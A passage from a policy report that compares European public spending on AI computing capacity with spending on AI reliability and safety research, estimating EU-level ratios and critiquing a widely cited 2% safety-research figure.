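Germany also has projects aimed directly at AI quality and certification, such as Mission KI, and DFKI has a centre for trusted AI. Their budgets are unknown, so they can't be compared with INESIA's €36 million or with France's spending on Confiance.ai. DFKI already receives part of the €50 million, so adding the cost of its trusted-AI centre to that sum could count some money twice.

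Public spending on AI capacity is also unclear. Germany hosts the JUPITER supercomputer, but this report has no figure for the German share of its cost. If a German consortium won a contract for a large Gigafactory, Germany could have to contribute €1 billion, because national governments must match EU money. At the current rate of funding, the six research centres would take 20 years to receive that much.

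In November 2025 Germany had no national institute comparable to France's INESIA. The Cour des comptes described France as the only EU member state setting up an AI safety institute, and the only one in the international network of such institutes. Germany was therefore outside an important forum where governments discuss how to test advanced models. The evidence here doesn't establish whether Germany joined the network or set up its own institute in 2026.

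The AI Office's role weakens the case for each member state to build its own testing team. But a well-funded institute in Germany, the EU's largest economy, could train specialists for the office and check its results independently.

*AI Preparedness*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIN-D, as a proven model for fast research funding. The think tank wants more agencies like SPRIN-D, and separately ranks basic research on AI safety among its most urgent recommendations. SPRIN-D could in principle fund such research, but its focus on breakthroughs may lead it to favour new types of model over years of testing.

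### The Netherlands

The Netherlands has one of the clearest national programmes on reliability. According to the OECD, ROBUST is a ten-year, €45 million programme to develop trustworthy AI systems, with 54 partners from universities, industry and civil society. Ten years is long enough for researchers to follow several generations of AI systems and find out which weaknesses persist, while most of the EU projects described earlier end after three or four years.

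Spread evenly, €45 million is €4.5 million a year, or about €83,000 a year for each partner. The OECD doesn't separate public money from what companies and other partners contribute, so the government may be paying considerably less than €45 million. As with the EU's grants, the "trustworthy" label doesn't show how much of the money goes to reliability.

Two Dutch organisations, TNO and Algorithm Audit, also receive public money through the AI Office's testing contract. That money comes from the EU, so it doesn't count as Dutch spending, but it may help keep Dutch specialists in the field between national grants.

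Because the Dutch capacity budget is unknown, the €45 million can't show that the Netherlands gives reliability a larger share than France does.

### Spain

Spain has by far the largest documented capacity spending of the three states other than France. It has dedicated €1.1 billion to a language technology plan, which pays for text and speech collections and for generative AI tools in Spanish and the country's other official languages. The €719 million for its Gigafactory stake is additional.

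The OECD lists 22 university chairs in Spain for research related to reliability, worth €16 million in total, or about €730,000 each. Their subjects include responsible AI, ethics and "green algorithms", which use less energy. Only some of this is reliability research. The EU's post-pandemic recovery fund pays part of the cost.

The language plan is worth nearly 70 times as much as the chairs. It could still make AI more reliable for some users. A model trained on very little Basque will probably make more mistakes in Basque, and better data should reduce them. Developers would also need to measure the mistakes that remain, but the plan's description mentions data and tools, not testing.

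Spain is also putting €200 million over 15 years into Spain Neurotech, a centre that combines brain science with AI. The table below leaves this money out because the share going to AI is unknown.

### Other member states

The OECD counted 65 AI research initiatives in 23 member states: 24 funding programmes and 41 research centres. It sorted them by how governments organise the money, not by the purpose of the research, so the count doesn't show how many are about reliability.

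A few of the descriptions mention reliability. Austria's FAIR-AI project, which is meant to help prepare for the AI Act, deals with human oversight of AI and with problems such as data shift, when a model receives data unlike its training data. The OECD gives no budget for the project.

Governments sometimes report AI spending on research and application separately without giving a figure for reliability, as Belgium does. The Research Foundation Flanders invests about €20 million a year in fundamental AI research and €73 million in AI innovation. Some of the €20 million could support studies of robustness or verification. The €73 million probably funds some ordinary product testing, but companies may never publish their own tests.

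### The four states compared

The table lists mixed research separately because assigning it all to either capacity or reliability would decide the comparison in advance. The amounts cover different years and should not be added together. "Unknown" doesn't mean that spending is zero or that a ministry publishes no figures. The audit report gives the French armed forces ministry's AI spending but doesn't show how much goes to reliability work. The figures above don't show which of the German, Dutch and Spanish ministries publish such a breakdown.

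| State | Capacity spending | Mixed research and testing | Reliability research and assurance | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €520 million planned for 2023–2025, of which €382 million committed by June 2025 | €499 million planned for 2023–2025, of which €447 million committed by June 2025 | €36 million planned for INESIA, with nothing committed by June 2025 | Confiance.ai's budget; purpose of the €655 million announced in 2026; Gigafactory contribution |
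| Germany | Unknown | €50 million a year for six AI centres | Unknown | Total federal AI spending; budgets of Mission KI and DFKI's trusted-AI centre; Gigafactory contribution |
| Netherlands | Unknown | Unknown | €45 million over ten years for ROBUST, including any private money | Total national AI spending; public share of ROBUST |
| Spain | €1.1 billion allocated to language technology; €719 million authorised for a Gigafactory stake | €16 million for 22 university chairs, partly EU money | Unknown | Amounts paid so far; reliability share of the chairs; assurance spending |

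## How large the gap is

The ratio of European spending on AI capacity to spending on AI reliability can be 22,000 to 1 or less than 5 to 1, depending on which figures are used. For EU money around 2026, a more careful calculation gives a best guess of 24 to 1, with a range between about 6 to 1 and about 113 to 1. This calculation uses planned budgets because the records of signed commitments are too patchy for a strict comparison.

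### Four ratios from published figures

| Capacity figure | Divided by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion InvestAI target | €9.08 million AI Office testing contract | about 22,000 to 1 |
| €10 billion ceiling for the Gigafactories | €9.08 million AI Office testing contract | about 1,100 to 1 |
| €1 billion of EU money for the Gigafactories' first phase | €9.08 million AI Office testing contract | about 110 to 1 |
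| €1 billion of EU money for the Gigafactories' first phase | €221.8 million research call of January 2026 | about 4.5 to 1 |

The ratio of 22,000 to 1 compares a political target with the advertised price of one contract. Private investors pledged most of the money, over five years, and might have invested some of it anyway. Warso (2026) raises this doubt in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, noting that venture capital funding for European AI companies had already risen from just over $10 billion in 2024 to around $17.5 billion in 2025. Warso and Keseru also mention a further €100 billion for AI announced in the EU's tech sovereignty package. Adding that to the target would raise the ratio to about 33,000 to 1, even if government spending on testing stayed the same.

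The ratios of 1,100 and 110 to 1 at least have public money on both sides. But most of the €10 billion is national money or depends on the next EU budget. The €1 billion is more certain. The EU would pay it over five years, while the testing contract lasts three. Per year, that is €200 million against €3 million, or 66 to 1. That ratio still leaves out every research grant.

Dividing by the research call's budget, by contrast, makes the EU look far more interested in reliability research than it is. That calculation counts the whole €221.8 million, even though none of the call's topics is mainly about reliability.

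### The strict comparison

A fair ratio would compare commitments by the same public payer in the same years. The available records don't allow this at EU level. The European Court of Auditors came closest with its count of signed AI grants, about €1.4 billion for 2021 and 2022. But the auditors probably missed most of the supercomputers, and they didn't sort the grants by purpose. The €7.4 million for ELSA, the network on safe and secure AI, would be about 0.5% of their total. Reliability's share must be at least that, because other projects surely contributed something, but there is no way to work out a maximum.

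France's records allow the comparison. Between 2023 and June 2025, the state committed €382 million to AI capacity, €447 million to mixed schemes and nothing to INESIA, its AI testing institute. Using yearly averages wouldn't change the ratio, because all three amounts cover the same period.

The ratio of capacity spending to reliability spending depends almost entirely on how much of the mixed schemes' money counts as reliability spending. If between a tenth and a quarter of it pays for reliability research, the ratio is between 18 to 1 and 6 to 1. If all of it counts, reliability received more than capacity, and if none does, there is no ratio because reliability spending is zero. The true ratio is probably higher, because the French strategy leaves out some of the country's largest computers, which the state pays for through other budgets.

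### An estimate for EU money

A rougher estimate for the EU is possible with planned budgets instead of commitments. The table includes only EU money and spreads multi-year budgets evenly over the years they cover.

| Item | Calculation | € million a year |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, including the first phase of the Gigafactories | €4.1 billion over 7 years | 585.7 |
| Capacity topics in the two research calls of January 2026 | One year's calls | 97.5 |
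| Mixed topics in the same calls | One year's calls | 98.0 |
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities | €110 million over 7 years | 15.7 |
| AI Office testing contract | €9.08 million over 3 years | 3.0 |
| AI Office safety unit | 40 staff at an assumed €100,000 each | 4.0 |
| Total | | 803.9 |

The Commission's larger figure of up to €10 billion for supercomputing and AI Factories would be unsuitable here because, as Warso and Keseru explain, it includes contributions from member states and private partners.

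The next step is to decide which items count as reliability research or assurance. The rest count as capacity, so the total stays the same.

| Definition | What counts as reliability or assurance | € million a year | Share of total | Capacity to reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The AI Office's contract and safety unit | 7 | 0.9% | about 113 to 1 |
| Middle | The same, plus a quarter of the mixed topics | 32 | 4% | about 24 to 1 |
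| Broad | The same, plus all the mixed topics and the testing facilities | 121 | 15% | about 6 to 1 |

The narrow definition is too strict because it excludes all reliability research from the mixed topics. The broad one includes the design of robot arms and companies' trials to improve their own products, and even so, capacity receives almost six times as much money as reliability. The middle estimate is the most realistic but depends on a guess about the mixed topics. If a tenth of their money went to reliability, the ratio would be about 47 to 1, and if half did, about 13 to 1.

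EuroHPC makes up nearly three quarters of the total, but its machines also run climate models and physics simulations. If only half of its budget were for AI, the middle ratio would fall to about 15 to 1. On the other hand, the AI Factories and Gigafactories came late in the seven-year period, so spreading the budget evenly over the period probably understates EuroHPC's AI spending in 2026.

The comparison also leaves out national money. Including the member states' matching share of EuroHPC's funding would raise the middle ratio to about 42 to 1. But that would count national spending only on capacity, because most countries' spending on reliability is unknown.

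The table also leaves out some EU spending on both capacity and reliability. The rest of Digital Europe's AI objective comes to about €284 million a year, nearly all of it probably for capacity. The European Innovation Council's support for AI companies came to about €147 million a year in 2021–2023. Unless this spending overlaps with EuroHPC's budget, the two together add about €431 million a year to capacity. On the reliability side, the table omits research topics in other calls, such as those on evaluating general-purpose models and protecting AI from manipulation. If these and similar topics received €18 million a year, the middle ratio would stay at 24 to 1. They could easily receive that much, since a single topic on safe and efficient frontier AI offers €44 million, so the omissions may have little effect on the ratio.

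Under all three definitions, the EU plans to spend several times as much on capacity as on reliability. The calculation doesn't establish much more than that, and a large ratio doesn't by itself show that reliability is underfunded.

### Total AI investment in the EU

One could also look at reliability's share of all AI investment in Europe. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI investment in the EU was €257 billion in 2023, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion depending on the assumptions. The estimate comes from *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, a working paper that the OECD prepared with the Commission.

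The estimates start with economy-wide totals from official statistics, such as how much each country invested in software or paid its information technology specialists. Each total is multiplied by the estimated share that concerns AI. For software and hardware, this share is the number of AI patents divided by the number of patents in information and communication technology. For research and development, it is the average of AI's share of all patents and its share of all scientific publications.

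The largest item is the pay of IT specialists, at about €101 billion. To estimate how much of IT specialists' pay to count as investment in AI, Fonteneau and colleagues divided the number of university places on courses with AI content by the number of IT specialists with degrees. The result for Germany was 24%, so they counted that share of German IT specialists' pay, or €31 billion. Many of those specialists may rarely work on AI, and a student on a course with some AI content may never do so.

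The method produces odd results in some smaller countries. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so their estimated AI investment in software and computers is zero. Lithuania had more AI patents than information technology patents, which is possible because the two categories are defined separately. Its AI share for software is therefore 133%, and unless the method caps this share, Lithuania's estimated investment in AI software is higher than its total investment in software.

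These errors matter less for the EU total, but they are a reason to treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* calls the method experimental. An earlier estimate by the Commission's research centre put EU investment in AI at €12.7–16 billion for 2020. Growth can't explain most of the difference between that estimate and the new total, because the new method puts investment in data and equipment alone at about €20 billion already in 2015.

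This also changes how to read the EU's goal of €20 billion of AI investment a year. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* describes the goal as largely met in 2023. The estimate is in fact nearly 13 times the goal, but includes things few people would have had in mind in 2018, such as €6 billion of investment in brands.

### The public part of the estimate

Fonteneau and colleagues attribute €69 billion, or 27% of the total, to the public sector, which they define as public administration and defence, education, and health and social work. They classify investment by who makes it, regardless of who funds it. A private hospital's diagnostic software therefore counts as public, and a robot that a factory buys with an EU grant counts as private. About 70% of the €69 billion is pay for IT specialists in those three sectors.

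This definition makes the €69 billion unsuitable for the ratios above, which compare budgets that governments and EU institutions control. Warso compared the Commission's €1 billion of funding calls for AI adoption with about €64 billion of public AI investment outside research. The definition complicates this comparison because some of the €1 billion will go to companies, whose investment the OECD counts as private. The comparison still shows that the Commission's calls are small next to what hospitals, schools and ministries spend.

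The estimate can't separate out reliability because its multipliers measure only whether something concerns AI. If a hospital employs one engineer to install a diagnostic model and another to check whether it misses tumours, both salaries enter the calculation in the same way. A patent for a faster model also has the same effect on the estimate as a patent for a method of detecting the model's errors.

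Adding a reliability share would require a second set of multipliers, such as the proportion of AI specialists who mainly test systems. Nobody appears to collect that figure. National statistics offices will start to record AI as a kind of software under new international accounting rules, and the first estimates are expected by 2029 or 2030. But those rules classify AI systems as assets and don't require offices to record why anyone built or tested them.

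### Where the 2% figure comes from

In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, written for a Commission consultation on AI in science, the think tank Centre for Future Generations claimed that other industries invest 50–90% of their research and development budgets in safety research, while the AI industry invests "only about 2%".

The footnote cites *We have no Science of safe AI*, a 2024 report that the same think tank published under an earlier name, the International Center for Future Generations. According to the report, 2% of published AI research concerns safety. A chart on the next page compares the same 2% with 90% for drug development, with the caption that pharmaceutical companies spend 45 times more than AI companies on safety. The 45 is 90 divided by 2, so the think tank mistook a share of articles for a share of spending, and it repeated the mistake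 in its response to the Commission.

The original count came from *The state of global AI safety research* by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO counted about 30,000 articles related to AI safety published between 2017 and 2022, about 2% of all AI research.

ETO trained software to sort the articles because there were too many to read. Staff first labelled a sample by hand according to a written definition. They wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were about safety. They then used the rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set and ran it on every English-language AI article in ETO's database. Some of the rules' errors will have passed into the classifier, and ETO describes its numbers as estimates.

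The definition is broader than reliability research because it includes bias, user training and how people interact with AI, as well as robustness, alignment, explainability and testing. A count limited to reliability research would probably be below 2%. The definition mostly excludes privacy research and work that only improves a model's general accuracy.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* updated the count a year later and found about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023, still about 2% of AI research. The number of safety articles published each year roughly quadrupled over the period, but AI research as a whole also grew quickly. ETO has since extended its data to 2024, and the country figures in its *AI safety* imply about 56,000 safety articles for 2019–2024. They don't include a new worldwide share.

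There is no equivalent of the 2% for Europe. ETO found that 18% of the safety articles from 2018–2023 had authors at European organisations, and that authors in Germany contributed to 2,588 articles in 2019–2024, about 5% of the world total. These figures are for Europe's share of safety research. Calculating safety's share of European AI research would also require the number of AI articles by European authors. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that safety's share was 5% for American authors in 2017–2021, so the European share might also be well above 2%.

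Safety's share of articles is a poor measure of its share of spending. A doctoral student can write a paper on robustness for the cost of a salary and a few weeks of computing, while a company may spend hundreds of millions of euros training one model and publish little about it. This suggests that safety's share of spending is below 2%. But companies also test their models without publishing the results, and ETO's count leaves out unpublished research of every kind, so the size of the difference between the two shares is unknown.

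The 2% also can't fill the gap in the OECD's estimate. Public-sector research and development on AI was about €5.4 billion in 2023, and multiplying this by 2% gives €108 million for safety. That figure would be right only if a safety article cost the same as any other AI article and the worldwide share also held for Europe's public sector.

The 2024 report also states that for every $250 of commercial spending on making AI more powerful, philanthropists spend $1 on making it safer. This comparison is sometimes used in the same way, but it leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety, so it can't show safety's share of all spending either.

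### Comparing AI with drugs, aircraft and software

The original figures also weaken the claim that other industries spend 50–90% on safety. The International Center for Future Generations gives about 90% for pharmaceutical research and development, counting quality assurance and clinical trials as safety spending. It says that aerospace, aviation and car companies spend "up to half of their budgets" on safety. The later response to the Commission uses this maximum of 50% as the minimum for other industries in general.

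The report cites one source that puts software verification and validation (checking that a program meets its specification and does what users need) at 30–50% of costs. Another puts debugging, testing and verification at 50–75% of development costs. For the most critical aircraft software, the report estimates that verification costs seven times as much as development, which would be nearly 90% of the two combined.

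According to the report, companies usually don't publish such breakdowns, and the numbers for most industries are hard to estimate. One link in the passage goes to a payroll website, so readers will struggle to check whatever figure it was meant to support. The drug and software figures at least fit what is generally known about those industries, where testing is expensive, but the figure for cars and aircraft has less support.

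Even if all the percentages are right, they describe a different activity from research on AI reliability. A drug trial tests one product, and the company must run it before selling the drug. Most large trials also measure whether the drug works. When a trial shows that a pill fails to lower blood pressure, the trial's whole cost counts towards the 90%, even if the pill harmed nobody. The same money in AI would pay for assurance, meaning tests of a particular model before release.

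In aircraft certification, too, the manufacturer has to show that a new design meets requirements regulators have already written, using methods engineers have relied on for decades. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, and the result applies to every wing of the same design. Researchers on AI reliability are still trying to develop such methods. They don't yet know how to prove that a large language model will behave well in situations nobody has tested, so a company could spend half its budget on testing and still have weak evidence.

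The drug industry's closest match to AI safety research would be research into better ways of predicting side effects. That must cost far less than drug trials, though the 2024 report gives no figure for it. The closest match to the trials is AI companies' spending on testing their own models, most of which is missing from the 2%. The ratio of 45 to 1 therefore compares money spent on testing products with articles on safety research.

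The two percentages also have different denominators from the EU's 4%. A drug company's research budget excludes its factories, whereas the EU total includes EuroHPC's supercomputers. Excluding the computers would make the EU total more like a research budget. In the January 2026 research calls alone, reliability's share of the AI money might be about 13%. That is well above 2% and well below 50%, but it is a share of research grants, whereas the drug companies' 90% is mostly spending on testing.

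Regulated industries are more useful as an example of who pays. Drug companies pay for their own trials, and public money goes mainly to the regulators that check the results. In 2024, AI experts calling for better-funded oversight noted that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million a year, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had $6.7 billion (University of Oxford, 2024). The ratio is 670 to 1, and both figures are public money for the same period. However, the FDA also inspects food and medical devices nationwide, and the AI institute was new and had no power to keep a model off the market.

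## The reasons given for funding capacity first

The EU could have good reasons to spend about 24 times as much on AI capacity as on reliability, since computing power might be scarcer, more urgent or more expensive. European leaders have a strong case for buying more computing power, but that case does little to justify the low spending on reliability research and testing. Doubling that spending would cost about €32 million a year, or around 5% of EuroHPC's yearly budget.

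### Dependence on foreign technology

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, set out the economic case in a report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). He attributed most of the productivity gap between the EU and the United States to the technology sector. He also warned that Europe's reliance on imports, including digital technology, left it vulnerable to coercion.

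According to the Draghi report, EU companies receive 6% of global funding for AI start-ups, compared with 61% for American companies. Draghi expected smaller and less well-funded European companies to struggle in the global race for AI chips, so he recommended a large increase in the AI computing capacity of public supercomputing centres. He suggested that these centres could give small companies free computing time in exchange for equity options or royalties.

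Commission President von der Leyen made access to computing power a political goal in Paris in February 2025, saying she wanted AI developers to compete on how innovative they were, not on their access to chips (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). At the launch of the Gigafactory call in 2026, Virkkunen called the sites "key to our technological sovereignty" (Eunews, 2026). The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

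The strongest argument for funding capacity first is that it insures Europe against losing access to American computing. If an American cloud company or the US government cut off access, European hospitals and factories would need somewhere else to run their AI. A large computing centre takes years to plan and build, so Europe has to start before a crisis.

Europe also depends on foreign models. In September 2025 Draghi said that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models the year before, China 15 and the EU only three, according to *EU leader in supercomputers (the second is Italian)* (Pascarella, 2025). *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the same numbers from Stanford University's AI Index. But the index counts "notable" models, and its figure of three covers all of Europe, so the EU's own number may be lower.

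One objection is that the Gigafactories will run on American chips. The think tank CEPS warns in *The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025) that Europe could become dependent on the software as well. Developers usually program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own set of tools, and a team that has built its models with CUDA can't easily switch to another supplier's chips. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) rates the risk of dependence as high for chips and medium to high for most of the software.

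Defenders of the plan can reply that dependence on a chip supplier is less dangerous than dependence on a foreign cloud company. A cloud company can close an account overnight, while chips already installed in Europe would normally keep working if the supplier stopped selling new ones. EU rules also bar technology suppliers from leading a Gigafactory consortium. In *AI Gigafactories*, the European Commission says it hopes that steady demand from the sites will encourage companies to design AI processors in Europe and eventually make them there.

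Other critics think the EU worries too much about producing technology and too little about using it. The think tank Bruegel objects that Draghi started from a narrow definition of the digital industries that covers only 5.5% of EU GDP, although companies throughout the economy use digital technology. CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026) describes a short-term dilemma between digital sovereignty and the faster spread of technology that is still mostly foreign.

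The insurance argument justifies some public computing centres. But a hospital that had to switch suddenly to a European model would need to know how often that model made mistakes, so if Europe wants a backup for foreign AI, it also needs people who can test the backup.

### Machines cost more than researchers

A government that cared equally about capacity and reliability would still spend far more on capacity, because training advanced models costs far more than employing researchers. Draghi cited an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown two- to threefold each year for eight years. He expected it to reach $1 billion for the next generation and $10 billion by the end of the decade. At €100,000 per person a year, the €100 million of EU money for the first phase of a medium Gigafactory would pay 200 researchers for five years.

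This explains much, but not all, of the gap. Without EuroHPC, the estimated ratio for EU money falls from 24:1 to about 6:1. The remaining money is mostly research grants, which pay for people and equipment in both capacity and reliability work. In the two research calls of January 2026, reliability might receive about 13% of the AI money, even though a researcher who studies a robot's failures probably costs about as much as one who designs its arm.

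How much Europe needs to spend on computing also depends partly on how it chooses to develop AI. *Europe's AI Imperative* (2025), by Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, calls for a rapid expansion of supercomputing, but it also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a breakthrough in AI doesn't require an enormous budget. CEPS recommends that Europe consider smaller, specialised models instead of trying to catch up with American and Chinese companies in generative AI. If such models are good enough for most factories and hospitals, Europe could meet part of its need for AI with less computing power.

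### Computing power for reliability researchers

Capacity spending can also support reliability research directly. Under the EU's 2024 rules, AI supercomputers should mainly be used to develop, test, evaluate and validate large general-purpose models and new AI applications, according to EU Reporter. The Council of the EU also emphasises that researchers need a lot of computing power to train and adapt advanced models.

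Some reliability research is impossible without AI capacity. To study a model's internal computations, researchers need a copy they can inspect, change and run thousands of times, not just access to a commercial chatbot. With enough public computing power, a European team could train a large open model for this kind of study.

Supporters of more safety research accept much of this argument. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), for example, favours research organisations that bring exceptional talent and computing power into one place.

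But the machines help only if reliability researchers can use them, and the Gigafactory tender reserves no computing time for those researchers. *The AI Gigafactory*, a critical article on policyreview.info, calls the EU a "minority tenant" because the private partners will control most of the capacity. The words "test, evaluate and validate" in the 2024 rules don't guarantee independent research either, because they also cover a company checking its own chatbot before release.

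Researchers also need salaries and data. To test whether a diagnostic model works with another hospital's scanners, a team needs scans from that hospital and doctors who can say which diagnoses are wrong, but the computing might take only an afternoon. A new supercomputer without new research posts would mainly let existing teams run larger experiments. This would still be useful for interpretability but would help much less with a study like this one.

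### What the AI Act makes developers pay for

One could also argue that developers should pay for reliability themselves, because they profit from AI and know their own systems best. The AI Act already requires many of them to control risks. In Paris, von der Leyen described the Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people and said that safety was "in the interest of business". On this view, public money for testing would cover a cost that companies ought to bear.

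The argument works fairly well for the largest general-purpose models, because the Commission can now enforce the rules and their providers can afford independent evaluators.

This argument is weaker for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and delayed the duties for these systems. Until the duties apply, the Act doesn't make developers pay for the tests and records it will later require. Many will do some testing anyway because customers insist on it or other product laws require it, as they do for medical devices. But during the delay, a public employer that wants independent evidence about a recruitment tool may have to pay for it or rely on the seller's claims.

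The delay also shows how quickly private funding for reliability work can disappear. If the EU relies on legal duties to make companies pay for this work, every postponement or exemption reduces the funding, even if the systems are no safer than before. A government that loosens the rules for companies therefore has a stronger reason to pay for some of the work itself.

Some European leaders want to lighten Europe's AI rules further. Draghi listed the AI Act's extra requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models as an example of rules that hold back innovation. He feared that only larger companies, many of them from outside the EU, could afford to comply with Europe's technology rules. Von der Leyen presented the Act as Europe's guarantee of safety and promised in the same speech to "cut red tape".

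Public research could ease this conflict. A company with a legal duty to look for faults still needs a method for detecting them. If a university developed a cheap and dependable way to test medical AI, a start-up could use it instead of paying consultants to invent one. The start-up would still pay for its own tests, as the law intends.

### How quickly research groups could grow

A shortage of researchers is a serious reason for caution, though neither von der Leyen's speech nor the Commission's announcement of InvestAI mentions it. Reliability research needs specialists whom technology companies also want to hire. If the EU suddenly multiplied its grants by ten, it might pay higher salaries for the same work or fund weak projects under a fashionable label.

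Doubling the funding looks manageable. An extra €32 million a year would employ about 320 people at €100,000 each. The Emerging Technology Observatory estimates that authors at European organisations contributed to roughly 8,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023. Its definition of safety is broad and many people write several articles, so this is not a count of available specialists. But a field of that size could probably fill 320 posts over a few years, partly by hiring its own doctoral students.

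A tenfold increase would require finding nearly 2,900 people and would almost certainly have to start more slowly. The EU could begin with doctoral training and computing time, which existing groups can use immediately.

Draghi found that many promising proposals to the European Research Council, which funds basic research, were rejected for lack of money. He recommended doubling the Council's support for basic research. His finding covers all fields, so it doesn't prove that good reliability projects lack funding. The Commission could show whether they do by publishing how many reliability proposals passed the quality threshold but received no money.

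### When extra safety resources help most

The totals are a less useful guide than how much an additional euro or hour of computing would achieve. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this question using a model of a single AI company. The company divides its computing power between making its AI models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In Gan's starting scenario, safety gets 5%, capability research 50% and customers 45%.

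The model assumes that half of the company's learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power. Engineers might learn from watching how people use existing models, for instance. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s. Compared with learning at a 5% share, the total is

learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%).

The same amount of computing power adds more learning where safety has received little so far. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% increases learning by about a fifth. Adding five percentage points at a company that already devotes 20% to safety would bring little more than half as much extra learning.

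Extra computing power also adds little if researchers learn mostly in other ways. If 90% of learning needed no dedicated computing power, doubling safety research's share of it would increase total learning by only 4%, compared with 41% if all learning needed it. The gain is smaller, too, in a field without good ideas. If each month of work produces a tenth as much knowledge, extra computing power adds a tenth as much.

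Early safety work reduces danger for longer because the knowledge it produces remains useful. In Gan's main scenario, each addition to safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later date by the same percentage. A company that doubles its safety share for the first six months of the 18-month period he considers lowers the danger by about 10% throughout the following year. If it waits until the last six months, it achieves the same reduction only at the end of the period, after most of the danger has passed.

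In the same scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety, with more of it early on, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. The 5% share is also an assumption, though it has some support. Anthropic, a leading company, reported using about 6% of its research computing power for safety in one week of 2026, which would be a smaller share of all its computing power.

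These numbers can't be applied to the EU budget. The 5% is a share of one company's computing power, while the EU's estimated 4% is a share of money that includes buying the machines, so their closeness is a coincidence. Gan's company also immediately applies what it learns to its own models, whereas European researchers would have to publish their results and hope that developers, most of them American, used them.

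The model does not include salaries, hiring or grant applications, although European groups may lack people more than processors. It also covers only the danger that humans lose control of AI. A study of why an AI system misses tumours could save many lives without affecting that danger.

The reasoning about small shares and early work may still apply to public research, if the first projects address the most promising questions and later ones can build on their results. But the square root is Gan's assumption, and nobody has measured how much more Europe would learn if it doubled its spending on reliability.

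### Who benefits from reliability research

The case for public funding begins with what economists call a public good, something that many people can use at once and that its producer can't easily keep from others. Suppose one company pays for research that reveals how to detect corrupted training data. Once the method is public, other companies, hospitals and regulators can use it too. The company bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will spend less on such research than would be best for everyone.

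Draghi made this argument for research in general. He wrote that breakthrough technologies bring substantial benefits for everyone and need large pools of capital. Yet only a tenth of public research spending in the EU is at EU level. He therefore supported some joint funding for European public goods, including breakthrough innovation. Reliability research fits the argument well because much of its value comes from preventing harm to people who never bought the product.

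Companies have their own reasons to fund reliability research. A supplier whose robots injure workers will lose customers, and a company that publishes good safety research may find it easier to hire. Anthropic's 6% shows that at least one company makes a real investment. But this money will tend to go to problems that affect a company's own products and reputation. A company has less reason to pay for a public test that might show that a rival's model is safer.

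A more awkward objection is that if reliability research benefits everyone, the EU could let Britain and the United States pay for it and read the results. Each member state could reason the same way about the others, which is a good reason to fund the research at EU level. But the EU as a whole could still be tempted to rely on research paid for elsewhere.

Waiting for other countries to do the research would have drawbacks, though. Foreign researchers may not study models in Basque or Estonian, or check whether a system works with European medical records. Research also gives the people who do it experience, which stays where they live. A test published in London is of little use to the AI Office if nobody in Brussels has enough experience to repeat it.

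### Does unreliability keep firms from using AI?

Another argument for reliability research is that it would help fill the new computing centres. CEPS claims that unreliable AI can't be deployed at scale in business, critical infrastructure or public services. If so, Europe could build the Gigafactories and find that companies have few uses for them. In the title of the longer CEPS report on the plan, *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (2025), Kyosovska and Renda ask whether the sites will be "cathedrals in the desert".

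CEPS gives no data for its claim, and much of the evidence on adoption suggests other obstacles. Draghi reported that 30% of large businesses in the EU had adopted AI in 2023, compared with 7% of small and medium-sized ones. He attributed the difference to size, since larger companies can spread the fixed costs over more revenue and have more skilled managers and more data. Models have improved greatly since then, so the percentages are out of date, but the explanation may still hold.

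Kasneci and colleagues list similar obstacles for smaller companies, which lack AI specialists and money for the initial investment. The European products available to them are often made for one sector and poorly connected. The last obstacle listed, which is closer to reliability, is that many small companies don't know how to manage the risks of AI or comply with the rules, and so can't adopt it with confidence.

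Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the London consultancy Evident, also blames a lack of know-how. She told Communications of the ACM that Europe has data scientists but too few people who can turn AI into a product or build it into a company's software. Her firm specialises in banking, and in her comparison American banks adopted AI faster than European ones. Both presumably had access to much the same technology, which suggests that unreliability is not the main obstacle.

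However, shortages of skill and reliability problems are hard to separate. A large bank can employ people to check a model's answers, while a workshop with ten employees has to trust the answers or do the work itself. An unreliable model is therefore more expensive for a small company to use, but the company's owner might report the obstacle in a survey as cost or expertise. To separate the two problems, researchers would have to ask what the company would need to spend on checking, and whether it had tried AI and given up.

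France's small AI competitions provide more direct but limited evidence. Sponsors rarely adopted the results, and the economy ministry blamed a lack of robustness testing. The sponsors had already put money into the projects, so a lack of interest in AI probably wasn't the reason.

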